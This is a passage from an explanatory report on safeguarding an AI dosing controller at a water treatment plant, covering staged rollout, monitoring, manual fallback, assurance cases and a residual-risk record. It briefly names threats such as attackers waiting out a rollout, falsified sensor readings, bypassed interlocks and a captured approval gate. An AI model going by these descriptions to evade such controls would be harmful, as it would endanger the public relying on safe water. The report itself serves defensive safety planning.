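The utility can limit the harm from an unforeseen fault by giving the AI control gradually. It can begin in shadow mode, where the learned controller calculates doses but the old controller still runs the plant. Engineers compare the two controllers' doses and investigate large differences. Next, the learned controller might run one of four treatment lines, so that a fault affects about a quarter of the water.

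The length of each stage limits what it can reveal. If a fault appears on one day in 50, a 60-day stage has a 70% chance of exposing it. For a fault that appears on one day in 500, the chance is 11%. A trial from January to March cannot show how the controller handles a heatwave, however many lines the controller runs. Some problems also appear only at full scale, like the queue of robotaxis waiting for confirmation in San Francisco. An attacker can also wait until the release is complete before attacking.

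Live monitoring can prevent harm only if it detects an attack before the harm occurs. Zorz reports that organisations in the 2026 SANS survey detected 41% of control-system incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in the two previous years. At the example plant, badly treated water reaches the outlet in four hours. Monitoring for intruders is therefore too slow to be the town's main protection, and an outlet valve that closes automatically when the chlorine level is wrong would protect it better. Monitoring is still useful for finding the cause and keeping the attacker from trying again.

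CISA and its partners name drifting process models and bypassed safety processes as significant risks of AI in control systems. Chlorine readings can reveal drift, but the utility has to monitor the interlock itself to notice a bypass.

### Running the plant by hand

If the AI and the central control system both fail, operators can still run many plants by hand, but this fallback may be less dependable than people often assume. As noted earlier, only 15% of respondents to the *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (SANS, 2026) said they could fully sustain critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable.

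The 15% therefore does not mean that all the other plants would stop. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. In an earlier SANS survey, from 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation. The two figures should not be compared, because an organisation can practise a plan for an afternoon without being able to keep it up for three days.

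Forty-eight hours may also be too short a target. According to Hinton, 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months.

Longer outages require more trained operators. If manual control of the example plant takes two operators on each of three daily shifts, there are 42 operator shifts to fill each week. With each operator working five shifts a week, the plant needs nine operators. At the earlier turnover rate of 15% a year, a utility that trained 12 before launch will have about seven left after three years. Those seven could cover a weekend outage by working extra hours, but not an outage that lasted a month.

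The drills often leave out the people who would do the work. Zorz reports that security leaders require plant managers and frontline operators in 58% of their exercises, and IT security staff in 83%. At the example plant, a realistic drill would have the night shift run the process without its usual screens and measure chlorine with a hand-held kit, because an attacker might have falsified the plant's sensor readings.

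Interest in this kind of resilience is growing. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that US policy on AI security should make keeping essential services running a central aim. The coalition is an industry group, but a utility can check the argument against its own drills.

### The assurance case

The utility must now work out what its calculations, test reports, audit records and drill results prove together. It can do this with an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The utility breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and records the assumptions and known doubts at every step.

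The example plant's main claim could be that outlet chlorine stays between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre whatever the AI orders. One supporting claim is that the dosing pump cannot deliver more than 1.8 kilograms an hour. The evidence is a measurement of the installed pump at full speed, and a known doubt is that somebody might replace the pump with a larger one. Another supporting claim is that the flow cannot fall below 60% of normal. If nobody has tested the minimum flow on the real equipment, the main claim is weak even if the pump measurement is good, because an argument is only as strong as its weakest necessary evidence. The 300 attack scenarios support a different part of the case, which is how often attackers would get far enough for these limits to matter.

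Writing down the safety case lets other people look for flaws in the argument as well as in the plant. But it can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. The utility can reduce this risk by paying an independent reviewer to look for reasons the claim might be false.

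Whatever the argument does not cover is residual risk. Singh and colleagues treat it as one of the eight parts that define a test environment, alongside items such as the system under test and the monitors, so testers have to record it from the start. After launch, each risk also needs an owner with the authority and budget to act on it. The example plant's record might begin like this:

| Remaining risk | What limits the harm | Owner | Review |
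|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical in the river uses up chlorine unusually fast | Sensors halfway and at the outlet | Water quality manager | After any industrial change upstream |
| An insider disables a physical limit | Locks, bypass log, monthly inspection | Head of maintenance | Every month |
| An attacker takes over the approval gate | Physical limits on dose and flow | Head of engineering | After every software update |
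| The control system is down for weeks | Manual operation, practised for 12 hours | Head of operations | After every drill |

If the utility had installed and tested these measures, its director could honestly sign a statement such as this one:

> In June, testers ran 300 attack scenarios in a digital twin against version 4 of our learned controller and version 2 of our AI agent. Modelled chlorine at the outlet stayed between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre in all of them. No scenario started from the chemical supplier's connection, and a script stood in for the operator. We do not know how likely other attacks are to succeed. We also rely on physical limits on the chlorine dose and the minimum flow, which we have tested on the real equipment. We expect these limits to keep the outlet within the safe range whatever the AI orders, as long as the pumps are running, the limits are in place, and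 the river water is between 2 and 22 °C and contains nothing that uses up chlorine unusually fast. An operator must approve every setpoint change that the agent proposes. We added this approval gate after the June tests and have not yet measured how often operators reject a wrong proposal. Our staff have run the plant by hand for 12 hours, but we have not shown that they could do so for longer. We accept the risks in the attached record, each of which has a named owner who can take the AI out of service. This statement expires after 12 months, or as soon as we change either model, the pumps, the physical limits or the approval gate.
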